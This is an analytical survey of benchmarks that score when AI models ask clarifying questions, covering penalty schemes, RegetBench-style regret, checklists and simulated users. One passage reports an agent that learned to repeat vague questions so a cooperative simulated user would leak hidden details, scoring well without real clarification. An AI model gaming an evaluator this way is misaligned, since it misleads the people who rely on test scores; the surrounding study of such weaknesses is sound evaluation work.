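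Most testers who penalize questions use the same penalty for each one. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) deducts 0.1 for each question in a game where the model must work out which object a user means. If a right answer is worth 1, a question improves the expected score only when it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Dong and colleagues also use a fixed penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A tenth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first.

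Clarifying questions may have drawbacks besides the effort of answering them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) investigates whether the exchange itself makes users feel understood and so affects how critically they judge the response. It compares people who first answered two clarifying questions with people who received a model's response straight away. If answering questions does make people more willing to accept a flawed response, measuring only the time they spend will understate the drawbacks of asking.

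Equal penalties are reasonable for describing how a model behaves, provided testers publish the two error rates separately, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model for a particular job. For that, testers could report the break-even ratio, such as the 4.1 in the invented example, so that a hospital and a search engine could each apply their own weights. When the test itself involves serious harm, such as deleting files, testers have good reason to build the weighting into the score.

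### Stating the assumption instead

The model can also act on its best guess and tell the user what it has assumed. In the email example, suppose the user takes three seconds to read "I've assumed you want a formal tone". If the assumption is wrong, the user can correct it in 40 seconds, instead of the 60 it takes to work out what is wrong with an unexplained draft. The expected time lost is 3 + 0.3 × 40 = 15 seconds. The table gives the expected time lost for each kind of reply in seconds, using the earlier figures for the question and the deletion.

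| Reply | Email draft | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 18 | 720 |
| Stated assumption | 15 | 723 |
| Clarifying question | 22 | 92 |

For the email, stating the assumption wastes the least time, provided the user notices it. If users overlook half of the wrong assumptions, the time lost rises to 18 seconds, the same as for a silent assumption. For the deletion, stating the assumption afterwards is useless because the files are gone. An agent that announces its plan and waits for approval before deleting anything is, in effect, asking a question.

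OpenAI's Model Spec makes the same distinction. Instead of asking a trivial question, the model may do better to make an assumption that the user can correct. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. The Model Spec treats asking "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. But when a user with no known preference asks for the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team is meant or give a comprehensive answer. A wrong guess would do little harm in either case, so the guidance probably differs because a wrong guess is more likely with the Giants. Three well-known teams have that name, and none is an obvious default.

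The Model Spec also advises models to ask and start preliminary work at the same time where possible. This reduces the delay a question causes, because the user doesn't have to wait for the work to begin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* treats asking and assuming as equally acceptable. It suggests telling the model to answer an ambiguous request with either up to three precise questions or two or three interpretations, each with its assumptions labelled.

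Answering several interpretations of a question can score higher than asking the user which one they meant if the scoring ignores reading time. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher with direct answers than with any of the interactive methods, as long as it did more than minimal reasoning. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and three television versions. The judge model didn't deduct points for length or for answering interpretations the user hadn't intended. Penalizing each word the user has to read, as REVOIR does when it decides whether to ask, would make the comparison fairer.

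## How is a conversation with several questions scored?

The two-by-two table records one decision per request, but a model that can ask several questions must decide after every reply whether it knows enough to answer and, if not, what to ask next. Suppose a model asks which Ronaldo the user means, is told "the Brazilian", and then asks twice more whether the user is sure. This counts as one true positive in the table, just as it would if the model had answered after the first reply.

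Luo and colleagues label every turn in ClarifyMT-Bench, but this solves only part of the problem. They wrote the conversations in advance, so the tested model's question has no effect on the reply that follows. Under their ideal rule, a model answers once it knows every required detail and no details conflict. But they didn't mark which details each request required, because this would have been expensive and open to dispute. A question about the wrong detail therefore scores the same as a question about the right one.

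### Choosing the next question and stopping

The number of questions a model needs can depend on the replies it gets. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model knows that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it asks whether the animal has gills and the reply is yes, the animal is the shark and the model should stop. If the animal is the turtle, the model also has to ask whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

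Huang and colleagues measure "final sufficiency", which is whether the facts a model has collected leave only one possible answer. They score the answer separately because a model can collect enough facts and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly without enough facts. On an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model chose the right answer in roughly 60–70% of cases using only the incomplete opening information. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished transcript of a guessing game, some identified the object more reliably than others.

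A good first question matters less when more information is missing. On logic puzzles with one missing fact, models that asked better questions in the first three turns more often got enough information to solve the puzzle (correlation 0.60). With three missing facts, this correlation disappeared, and models that kept asking for longer did better. Models usually recovered from a bad first question. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that obtained enough information was within five percentage points whether the first question asked for a needed fact or only the second did. The order of questions can also matter. On medical decision trees, models that asked the right questions in the wrong order gave less accurate answers, even when they obtained every fact they needed.

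A ranking based on one question may not hold for three. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a test for search agents, allowed models up to three questions and scored the results out of 100. GPT led with one question, but ERNIE, a model from Baidu, led with three. With two questions, every model gained 6.2 to 7.6 points over its starting score. With three, the best gain was 8.9 points, but some models stopped improving or declined slightly. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a similar limit on software tasks, where success levelled off as agents asked more questions and users could answer a smaller share of them.

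### One score for the whole conversation

RegretBench, the test by Ta and colleagues, combines the result and the burden of asking in a single number. Each request comes with a list of possible meanings, and the simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words before it must answer. For each conversation:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the intended meaning and 0 if it doesn't. The cost is a fixed weight multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes. The model also loses points for asking questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, asking questions after the meaning is clear, or failing to answer before the limit. It loses points even when the user gives an uncertain, off-topic or contradictory reply.

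Some requests are harder than others, so Ta and colleagues also compare each model with a reference planner. This program is given each request's possible meanings and chooses from a prepared set of questions.

regret = planner's reward − model's reward

normalised regret = regret / (planner's reward − reward for the best immediate answer)

Suppose a user is equally likely to mean either of two players called Ronaldo. An immediate answer is right half the time, for an average reward of 0.50. The planner asks one question, which deducts 0.02 from the reward, and always gets the right player, for a reward of 0.98. Asking can therefore add 0.48 to the reward. A model with a reward of 0.74 has a regret of 0.24 and a normalised regret of 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, so it has achieved half of that gain. A model with a reward of 0.30 has a normalised regret of 1.4. Any value above 1 means that the model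 would have done better to answer at once.

The table shows some of the results on factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
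| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4% | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and its reward was a third lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tied on reward because Gemini was right about five percentage points more often, while GPT-4.1 had shorter conversations and fewer penalties. K2Think V2 was right in 74% of conversations, but its reward was far below zero.

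Ranking models by regret is almost the same as ranking them by reward, because for nearly every model the two add up to about 0.996, which must be the planner's average reward. The planner seems to lose almost no reward by asking questions, presumably because it selects them instead of writing them out. A model that always found the right meaning but wrote as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model with the smallest penalty for length, would still have a regret of about 0.1.

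Normalised regret is more useful because it shows whether asking was worthwhile. On 377 product searches, where the model had to find out which product the user wanted, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. By this measure, Llama 4 Maverick gained almost nothing by asking, and the other two would have done better to recommend a product immediately.

### Charging for words instead of questions

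Because the cost depends on tokens, a wordy model can lose points even if it asks no questions. K2-V2 asked roughly two questions per thousand conversations, but its cost was 57% higher than GPT-4.1's. That comparison may be unreliable, because K2-V2's published success minus its cost and penalties is 0.07, not the published 0.27. GPT-5 Mini, whose figures are consistent, asked 28% fewer questions than Llama 4 Maverick but had a 33% higher cost.

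K2Think V2, the extreme case, asked about four questions per conversation, and its cost per message was about 17 times GPT-4.1's. Ta and colleagues don't say whether a model's reasoning counts towards its tokens. Turning reasoning on didn't raise the cost for Qwen 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash, so for those two it probably doesn't count. K2Think V2 may write its reasoning as part of the reply. If its messages had cost the same as GPT-4.1's, its reward would have been about zero instead of −4.24, so most of the loss comes from the length of its text. The model also asked too much, since zero is still below the roughly 0.4 available for an immediate answer.

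Penalizing length makes some sense, and REVOIR does it too, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much work a question creates for the user. "What is the serial number?" is only a few tokens long, but the user may have to find the machine to answer it. Ta and colleagues don't include a penalty for the user's replies.

They also don't give the weight on tokens or the size of each penalty, so readers can't adjust them, but readers can make their own comparison from the success rates and question counts. If each question subtracts a fraction c of the value of a right answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.839 − 1.38c and GPT-4.1 scores 0.793 − 1.20c. Gemini is the better choice if c is below about 0.25, meaning a right answer is worth more to the user than avoiding about four questions.

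The best rule for when to stop asking also depends on the penalty for each question. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, the best simple strategy with a penalty of 0.01 was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. With a penalty of 0.05, it was to ask exactly five questions. RegretBench's results use a single set of weights, although Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

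### Counting three kinds of mistake

Dutta and colleagues count mistakes separately instead of combining them. Each of their simulated users has a short list of preferences that settle what the request means, and answers only from that list. If the model gives an answer based on the wrong reading, the user corrects it and the conversation continues, for up to ten turns. The researchers count three "dissatisfaction signals":

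- An incorrect assumption is a preference that the user has to correct because the model didn't ask about it.
- A repeated question is about something the model has already asked or the user has already revealed.
- An irrelevant question is about something that isn't on the user's list.

The clean-interaction rate is the share of conversations with none of these mistakes. It is separate from accuracy, because a model can interpret the request correctly and still get the fact wrong.

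An irrelevant question counts for less early in a conversation, when the model has little to go on:

weight = 1 / I^(1 − r/n)

I is the number of sensible readings of the request, n is the number of preferences, and r is the number of preferences settled so far. "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" could refer to either of two players and to goals for club or country, which makes four readings and two preferences. An irrelevant question counts as 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once the user has said which player, and 1 once both preferences are settled. Dutta and colleagues argue that without this discount, the score would push models towards guessing. But the discount grows with the number of readings, so with 100 readings, an irrelevant question at the start would count as only 0.01, even if it annoyed the user a lot.

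GPT-5.4 was tested with five sets of instructions on 3,649 versions of ambiguous AmbigQA questions, with one version for each possible meaning. The first three columns of figures are averages per conversation.

| Instructions | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Clean interactions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 31.8% | 63.5% |
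| Consider whether a follow-up question is needed | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 30.3% | 65.7% |
| Ask when simulated readings vary (Intent-Sim) | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 29.6% | 62.0% |
| Always clarify | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.20 | 24.6% | 59.8% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.10 | 39.5% | 64.7% |

Telling the model to clarify every ambiguity and assume nothing cut incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. It also raised repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83 and more than doubled the length of the conversation. For each incorrect assumption avoided, the model asked about five more questions that were scored as repeated or irrelevant. Some of the repetition came from asking for finer detail on a point the user had already settled. For example, after a user explained that "why" referred to capability, not motivation, a model might then ask what kind of capability.

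The effect depends on the task. When the model drew charts from tables of data, the same instruction raised the clean-interaction rate from 19.9% to 29.6%, because it added few repeated questions. The instruction lowered the rate from 36.0% to 17.4% when the model wrote database queries.

To write the optimised prompt, Dutta and colleagues had an AI coding tool review 600 GPT-5.4 conversations, half with no instructions about ambiguity and half with the instruction to clarify. The tool looked for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt to prevent them. The resulting prompt tells the model to accept each reply as final, follow well-established conventions without asking, and put all its questions in one message. It also warns the model not to assume the user means the most famous reading.

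The last rule about messages may not suit every task. On their logic and gene-regulation problems, Huang and colleagues found that models often got more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, since a later question can build on an earlier reply. On their maths problems, however, models limited to one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

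Compared with no instructions, the optimised prompt reduced incorrect assumptions by 0.13 per conversation but added 0.12 repeated or irrelevant questions. That is a good trade if a wrong assumption bothers the user more than a wasted question. Dutta and colleagues call the result "Pareto-optimal", a standard that four of the five strategies in the table meet, including having no instructions and always clarifying. It means that no other strategy is at least as good on all three signals and better on one. The prompt's clearer advantage is its clean-interaction rate, almost eight points higher than with no instructions.

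Part of that advantage may arise because the optimised prompt includes a statement that the queries are ambiguous. The instruction to always clarify also includes this information, but the model with no instructions has to detect the ambiguity itself. Every query in the test is ambiguous, so the results don't measure how many unnecessary questions the prompt would cause on clear requests.

### Scoring against a checklist

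AskBench, from *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), gives each request a checklist of points that the tested model must settle before answering. The requests are maths, medical, science and reasoning questions that a language model altered. In one set of 400, it removed important details, and the checklist lists what is missing. In another 400, it added confident false claims, and the checklist lists the claims that the tested model must correct. A judge model classifies each of the tested model's messages as a question or an answer, plays the user, and tracks the checklist.

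The three scores are:

- Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right.
- Coverage is the share of answered requests on which the model settled every point before answering.
- The redundant-question rate is the share of conversations with at least one question after every point was settled.

Coverage is stricter than the recall used in HiL-Bench. A model that obtains three of four missing details gets no credit for coverage, while its recall would be 75%. These are the results on requests with missing details:

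| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Redundant-question rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask for missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to correct false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered at least 44% of the requests without settling every item on the checklist. Many of the requests are multiple-choice questions, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. Some of the removed details may also have been unnecessary, since Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the requests and found a few checklist items that weren't strictly needed for the answer.

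The redundant-question rates of zero are less impressive given how few chances the models had to ask a redundant question. A conversation has at most three messages from the model, and the last must be an answer. A redundant question is therefore normally possible only if the model covers the whole checklist with its first message and then asks another question. In the reviewed requests, the checklist had 3.7 points on average, and the larger models rarely completed it. The two trained models asked a redundant question in roughly 4% and 17% of the conversations where they covered the whole checklist.

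The rate also doesn't count irrelevant questions asked before the checklist is complete. In training, Zhao and colleagues deducted 0.8 points for a message that asked about no checklist item, but their test scores don't include this penalty. A separate test called IN3, which includes some clear requests, showed another drawback of training. The original Qwen model answered all the clear requests directly, while the two trained versions did so for 62.5% and 50% of them. Every published rate for clear requests is a multiple of one eighth, so the test probably had only eight such requests.

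A model's score can depend more on the rules about turns than on the quality of the conversation. In a stricter version of AskBench, the model's first message must contain only questions and its second must be the answer. Under these rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on requests with false claims fell from 84.0% to 1.0%, because it answered in its first message on 387 of the 400 requests. Users would often want the model to correct a false claim and answer the question in one message.

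The checklist scores are also less reliable than the accuracy scores. When Zhao and colleagues had three judge models score the same 50 conversations, each pair of judges agreed 96% to 98% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 60% to 80% of the time on which checklist points the tested model had covered during the conversation.

### One dialogue under three scores

The tests differ most in how much they penalize one extra question. Suppose a user asks how many goals Ronaldo scored for his country and means the Brazilian. The model asks "Which Ronaldo?", the user says "The Brazilian", and the model answers "62". The table shows how each method would score this dialogue, three versions of it with one extra question, and a wrong guess. The RegretBench scores use a penalty of 0.05 per message, about the average for GPT-4.1.

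| What the model does | RegretBench | Dissatisfaction signals | AskBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only "Which Ronaldo?" | Loses 0.05 for the question | No mistakes | Full coverage |
| First asks whether the user wants a list of matches | Loses another 0.05 and a penalty | Half an irrelevant question | No charge, but uses one of two chances to ask |
| Asks "The Brazilian, right?" after the reply | Loses another 0.05 and a penalty | One repeated question | One redundant conversation |
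| Asks about a list of matches after the reply | Loses another 0.05 and a penalty | One irrelevant question | One redundant conversation |
| Answers "146" without asking | Loses the whole point for success | One incorrect assumption | Wrong answer, no coverage |

Only RegretBench penalizes the question the model needed to ask. It is also the only one in which wording matters, since a confirmation twice as long would get a penalty of about 0.10 instead of 0.05. Under the dissatisfaction signals, a second "The Brazilian, right?" would count as another repeated question, but AskBench marks a conversation as redundant only once. LHAW is more lenient still about the number of questions. Its judge model can mark an agent's questions as too burdensome for what they achieved only if the agent asked at least three. The judge marks repeated and unnecessary questions separately.

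The three methods also treat the trade-off between asking and guessing differently. In RegretBench, a wrong guess counts against a model as much as about 20 short questions, before any penalties. In the clean-interaction rate, a wrong guess counts the same as a single repeated question, because either one means the conversation is not clean. AskBench reports its three scores separately and leaves the weighting to the reader.

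This can reverse the ranking of two strategies. In Dutta and colleagues' AmbigQA results, GPT-5.4 had a higher clean-interaction rate with no instructions about ambiguity than when told to always clarify. But always clarifying avoided 0.53 incorrect assumptions per conversation and added about 2.6 repeated or irrelevant questions. If each incorrect assumption loses a full point and each of those questions loses 0.05, as in the table, always clarifying scores about 0.4 points higher per conversation. The order reverses again if the penalty per question exceeds about 0.2.

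## How is the user who answers the questions simulated?

In most of these tests, the user is a program, usually a language model with instructions on what to reveal. The same question can get all the information from one simulator and none from another, so a model's score depends partly on how well its way of asking suits the simulator.

Suppose a user asks for a list of the quick pit stops in a motor-racing database, but doesn't say that "quick" means less than 2.5 seconds or that they want only last season's races. The table shows how the rules of four tests apply to this request.

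| Test | "Can you tell me more about what you need?" | "How short is a quick stop?" | "I've used three seconds and all seasons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | Possibly both details, possibly "I don't have that information" | "Under 2.5 seconds" | No correction once the agent has finished |
| HiL-Bench | "irrelevant question" | The stored answer, 2.5 seconds | No correction once the agent has finished |
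| Dutta and colleagues' test | "Please proceed with your best judgment" | "Under 2.5 seconds" | Both details |
| SWE-Clar | A request to say which part to discuss first | "Under 2.5 seconds" | A correction before coding starts, none afterwards |

### Broad questions to a user who knows everything

In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues use GPT-4o to simulate the user. They told it to provide any information directly related to the agent's question and set no limit on how much one reply can reveal. The agent can contact the user at most three times, so it benefits from covering as much as possible in each message.

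A broad question doesn't always get a useful answer from the simulated user. Llama 3.1 70B asked about known workarounds and was told "I don't have that information". On another issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked which method was failing, and the simulated user named it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a model can exploit a cooperative user. Its simulated user revealed the next hidden detail when asked questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" An agent trained with this simulator soon learned to repeat such questions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training but kept the cooperative one for testing, so an agent could still score well by asking vague questions.

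Telling the simulator to reveal less doesn't fully stop it from revealing too much. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulator had instructions to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. A judge model found that 31% of its answers to one trained assistant still contained two or more hidden details. Of the details it gave, 81% came in reply to questions that named a topic but not the exact detail, and only 1% were ones the assistant hadn't asked about at all.

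Ambig-SWE's simulated user also knows which files the agent needs to change. Many people who report a bug wouldn't know this, and an agent can find it in the code. The table shows how often agents obtained the file locations and what share of issues they fixed with and without them.

| Model | Issues where it obtained the locations | Fixed without locations | Fixed with locations |
|---|---|---|---|
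| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 19% | 55% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 38% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 4% | 6% |

Five of the six models fixed a larger share of issues when they had the locations. The agents chose when to ask, so the issues with locations may differ in difficulty from those without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had locations for only about 45 issues. If the gain is real, some of the benefit that Ambig-SWE attributes to clarification comes from the simulated user doing part of the agent's searching.

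### Wording that matches the registry

HiL-Bench gives the simulator much less freedom. For each blocker, Scale Labs stored a description, the answer and several phrasings of a question that should release it. Llama 3.3 70B compares each of the agent's questions with these entries and decides only whether to release the stored answer, so the simulator can't invent an answer or add a hint.

HiL-Bench's matcher rewards narrow questions that resemble the stored ones. It rejects questions about the general subject and releases at most one answer per question. An agent that asks "How short is a quick stop, and which season do you mean?" gets only one of these details, although most people would answer both parts. The simulator in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) also matches questions to stored keywords, but it releases both answers when asked "which city and what occasion?" An agent that combines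 its questions will therefore look more efficient there than in HiL-Bench.

Scale Labs checked the matcher against human labels and found 97% precision and 91% recall, which means the matcher rejected about 9% of valid questions. If an agent asked one valid question about each of four blockers, the matcher would accept all four only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴), assuming its errors are independent. Otherwise the agent would have to rephrase at least one valid question, which would lower its question precision. Scale Labs considers rejecting a valid question the more harmful error, yet by these figures the matcher does so about three times as often as it accepts an invalid one.

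Where recall on a task was below 80%, the researchers added more phrasings until it reached at least 85%. This helps with the kinds of questions they had already seen, but a new model that words its questions differently could have more of them rejected.

### Guessing first and waiting for a correction

In Dutta and colleagues' test, the simulated user answers only from its list of preferences. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement. When the user corrects a wrong answer, it reveals every preference the answer violates.

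This makes guessing an efficient way to get information. In the pit-stop example, a model that answers immediately and gets both details wrong receives both corrections, so it can answer correctly on its second turn. A model that asks about one detail at a time needs three turns. The wrong first answer doesn't lower the accuracy score, which applies only once the model has settled on the user's meaning, but it does raise the separate count of incorrect assumptions and lower the clean-interaction rate.

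The design also assumes that users notice when a model has answered the wrong question, which they may not if they see only a number. For factual questions, Dutta and colleagues tell models to state their assumptions, which would help a real user notice the mistake, but the rule for corrections doesn't require it.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks with software tools, has a stricter rule. Its simulator may correct a wrong value only if the agent has stated it explicitly and can still change the action. An agent can therefore get hidden information by stating an assumption.

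A system may also ask fewer questions if the simulated user corrects its wrong answers, as REVOIR did with the highest word limits in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

### Restricted and unrestricted replies compared

Dutta and colleagues compared their simulator with the more common design, in which a single language model writes the user's replies freely. They tested GPT-5.4 in 600 conversations with each design, on factual questions, database queries and charts. They built each design on two models, GPT-5 and the much smaller Phi-4. The figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated runs.

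| Measure | GPT-5, free replies | GPT-5, preference list | Phi-4, free replies | Phi-4, preference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tested model | 63.2% ± 6.9 | 61.7% ± 0.9 | 45.4% ± 14.5 | 62.2% ± 0.4 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.98 | 2.23 | 2.56 | 3.02 |
| User accepted an answer that violated a preference | 5.3% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| User made something up | 0% | 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
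| User revealed too much | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

When GPT-5 simulated the user, free replies and the preference list gave similar accuracy, although results with free replies varied much more between runs. With Phi-4 as the user, accuracy fell by 18 points under free replies but held steady with the preference list. GPT-5.4 was the tested model throughout, so a tester using Phi-4 with free replies would have blamed GPT-5.4 for the simulator's mistakes.

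*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also found that a simulator can be too small to be reliable. When the researchers checked eight cases by hand, a model with 7 billion parameters gave replies that fitted the user's meaning in all eight, while one with 3 billion did so in only one.

The free-reply simulator's prompt contained the same preference list, an instruction to answer from it, and nearly the same fallback line. The experiment therefore compares a language model prompted to follow these rules with a program that enforces them. It doesn't show how much a simulator without such rules would reveal.

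Dutta and colleagues say that conversations with their simulator were longer because it revealed less. This can explain only a small part of the difference. With GPT-5, free replies revealed too much in an additional 1.4% of conversations, and the average conversation was 0.25 turns shorter. Each of those additional conversations would have had to be about 18 turns shorter to account for the whole difference, but conversations were limited to ten turns.

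Leaks can be more serious when the simulator knows the solution. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a test for agents that write database queries, reports that ordinary simulators often gave away details of the correct solution when they should have refused to answer. Its own simulator classifies each question before writing a reply. Depending on the setup, it correctly handled 87.3% to 97.3% of the questions it should have refused.

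Restricting the simulator doesn't remove every error. *MultiVerse* cites an earlier test, τ²-bench, which found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with a simulator carried over from earlier work, and in 16% of conversations on a new set of tasks with a more constrained user.

### A second model that checks the replies

In SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues used one model to play the client and another to supervise it. The client has the complete requirements and drafts each reply. The supervisor checks that the draft is accurate, fully answers the question and doesn't reveal unrelated requirements. It sends faulty drafts back with an explanation, and the coding agent sees only the approved version.

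If the agent asks for all the requirements at once, the client must ask which part the agent wants to discuss. The supervisor rejects a draft in which the client picks a part itself and explains its rules. A focused question gets a full answer, including any conditions needed to make it accurate. The client also confirms or corrects a design that the agent proposes, even if the agent hasn't asked a question. SWE-Clar therefore rewards agents that go through the project one decision at a time, and a stated proposal can be as useful as a question.

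These rules may partly explain why agents stopped asking questions while many requirements were still hidden. Agents could ask unlimited questions, but by the end of the conversation the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model.

The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies (13%) for revision. Of those, 46.0% went from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 242 correct replies, or 5.5% of the total. Another 43.7% were correct both before and after revision. The supervisor may have objected to how much these drafts revealed, or been mistaken. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 3,857 replies that passed the first check were wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna played both the client and the supervisor, so the two may have missed the same errors.

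### Vague and contradictory users

A simulated user can follow its rules and still be easier to deal with than many real users. Ta and colleagues therefore tested two models in RegretBench with three kinds of simulated user. The cooperative user usually gives the missing detail when the model asks for it. The vague user may hesitate or give only part of it, and the contradictory user sometimes gives conflicting information.

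A program tries to match each of the model's questions to a difference between the possible meanings, such as whether a contestant is male or female, and GPT-5 Nano writes the reply. The model gets no information if its question matches none of them. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes rejects a useful question, as HiL-Bench's matcher does.

| Model | User | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
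|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Llama found the right meaning more often than Qwen with every kind of user. On reward, Qwen led by less than 0.001 with the cooperative user, but Llama led by 0.09 with the contradictory user. A test with only cooperative users would not have shown Llama's lead in reward.

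Qwen's reward was 0.165 lower with the contradictory user than with the cooperative one, mostly because the conversations were longer. Extra text accounts for 0.090 of the drop, lower success for 0.040 and penalties for 0.035. Qwen couldn't have avoided all of these penalties, because RegretBench deducts points when the user contradicts itself. With the contradictory user, Qwen's normalised regret was 1.00, which means that it gained nothing by asking.

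The contradictory user still provides plenty of reliable information. The reference planner's reward, calculated by adding a tested model's reward and regret, fell only from about 0.996 to 0.989, so the planner must still have found the right meaning almost every time. Unlike the tested models, the planner had a model of how the user replies.

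## How do simulated users differ from people, and how does this bias the scores?

Testers can check whether a simulated user follows its rules. *ABISS* (2026), a test of systems that write database queries, includes an audit of its simulator. When the simulator classified a question as relevant and used hidden information to answer it, the classification was correct 99.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulator revealed hidden information only in response to relevant questions, but it doesn't show that a person would have given the same answers.

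To learn how simulated users bias the scores, researchers have to replace the simulator with people. Two studies did this with customer-service tasks, but they mainly measured whether the agent completed the tasks, so they offer only indirect evidence about clarification. A third measured clarification directly, using planning tasks in which the agent had to ask for missing facts.

### People in place of the simulated customer

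The customer-service tasks come from τ-bench, a test of agents that work for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays a customer, following written instructions such as to return an air purifier. The agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models, all playing customers from the same 165 tasks. Three people played the customer in each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

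They summarised the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- D1 compares writing style.
- D2 compares how much information customers give and how early.
- D3 compares expressions of doubt or certainty, and the customers' own questions.
- D4 compares signs of frustration and changes of approach.
- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty.
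- Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

Each of the first four parts averages several measures, and each measure gets the score

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

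The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93 (the paper's two tables give 92.9 and 92.7). Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 74 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro about 61. GPT-4o, which plays the user in Ambig-SWE, scored about 70.

The index doesn't measure how well a simulator answers the agent's clarifying questions. D3, labeled "clarification", counts only what the customer asks. A simulator could score well on it and still reveal every hidden detail the first time the agent asks.

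D2 is more relevant, because an agent has less to ask about when the customer volunteers the details. UserLM-8B, a specialised simulator, gave 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave both in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The human customer typed only the name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, later wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. Since both began by giving the same two facts, some of the difference may have been luck.

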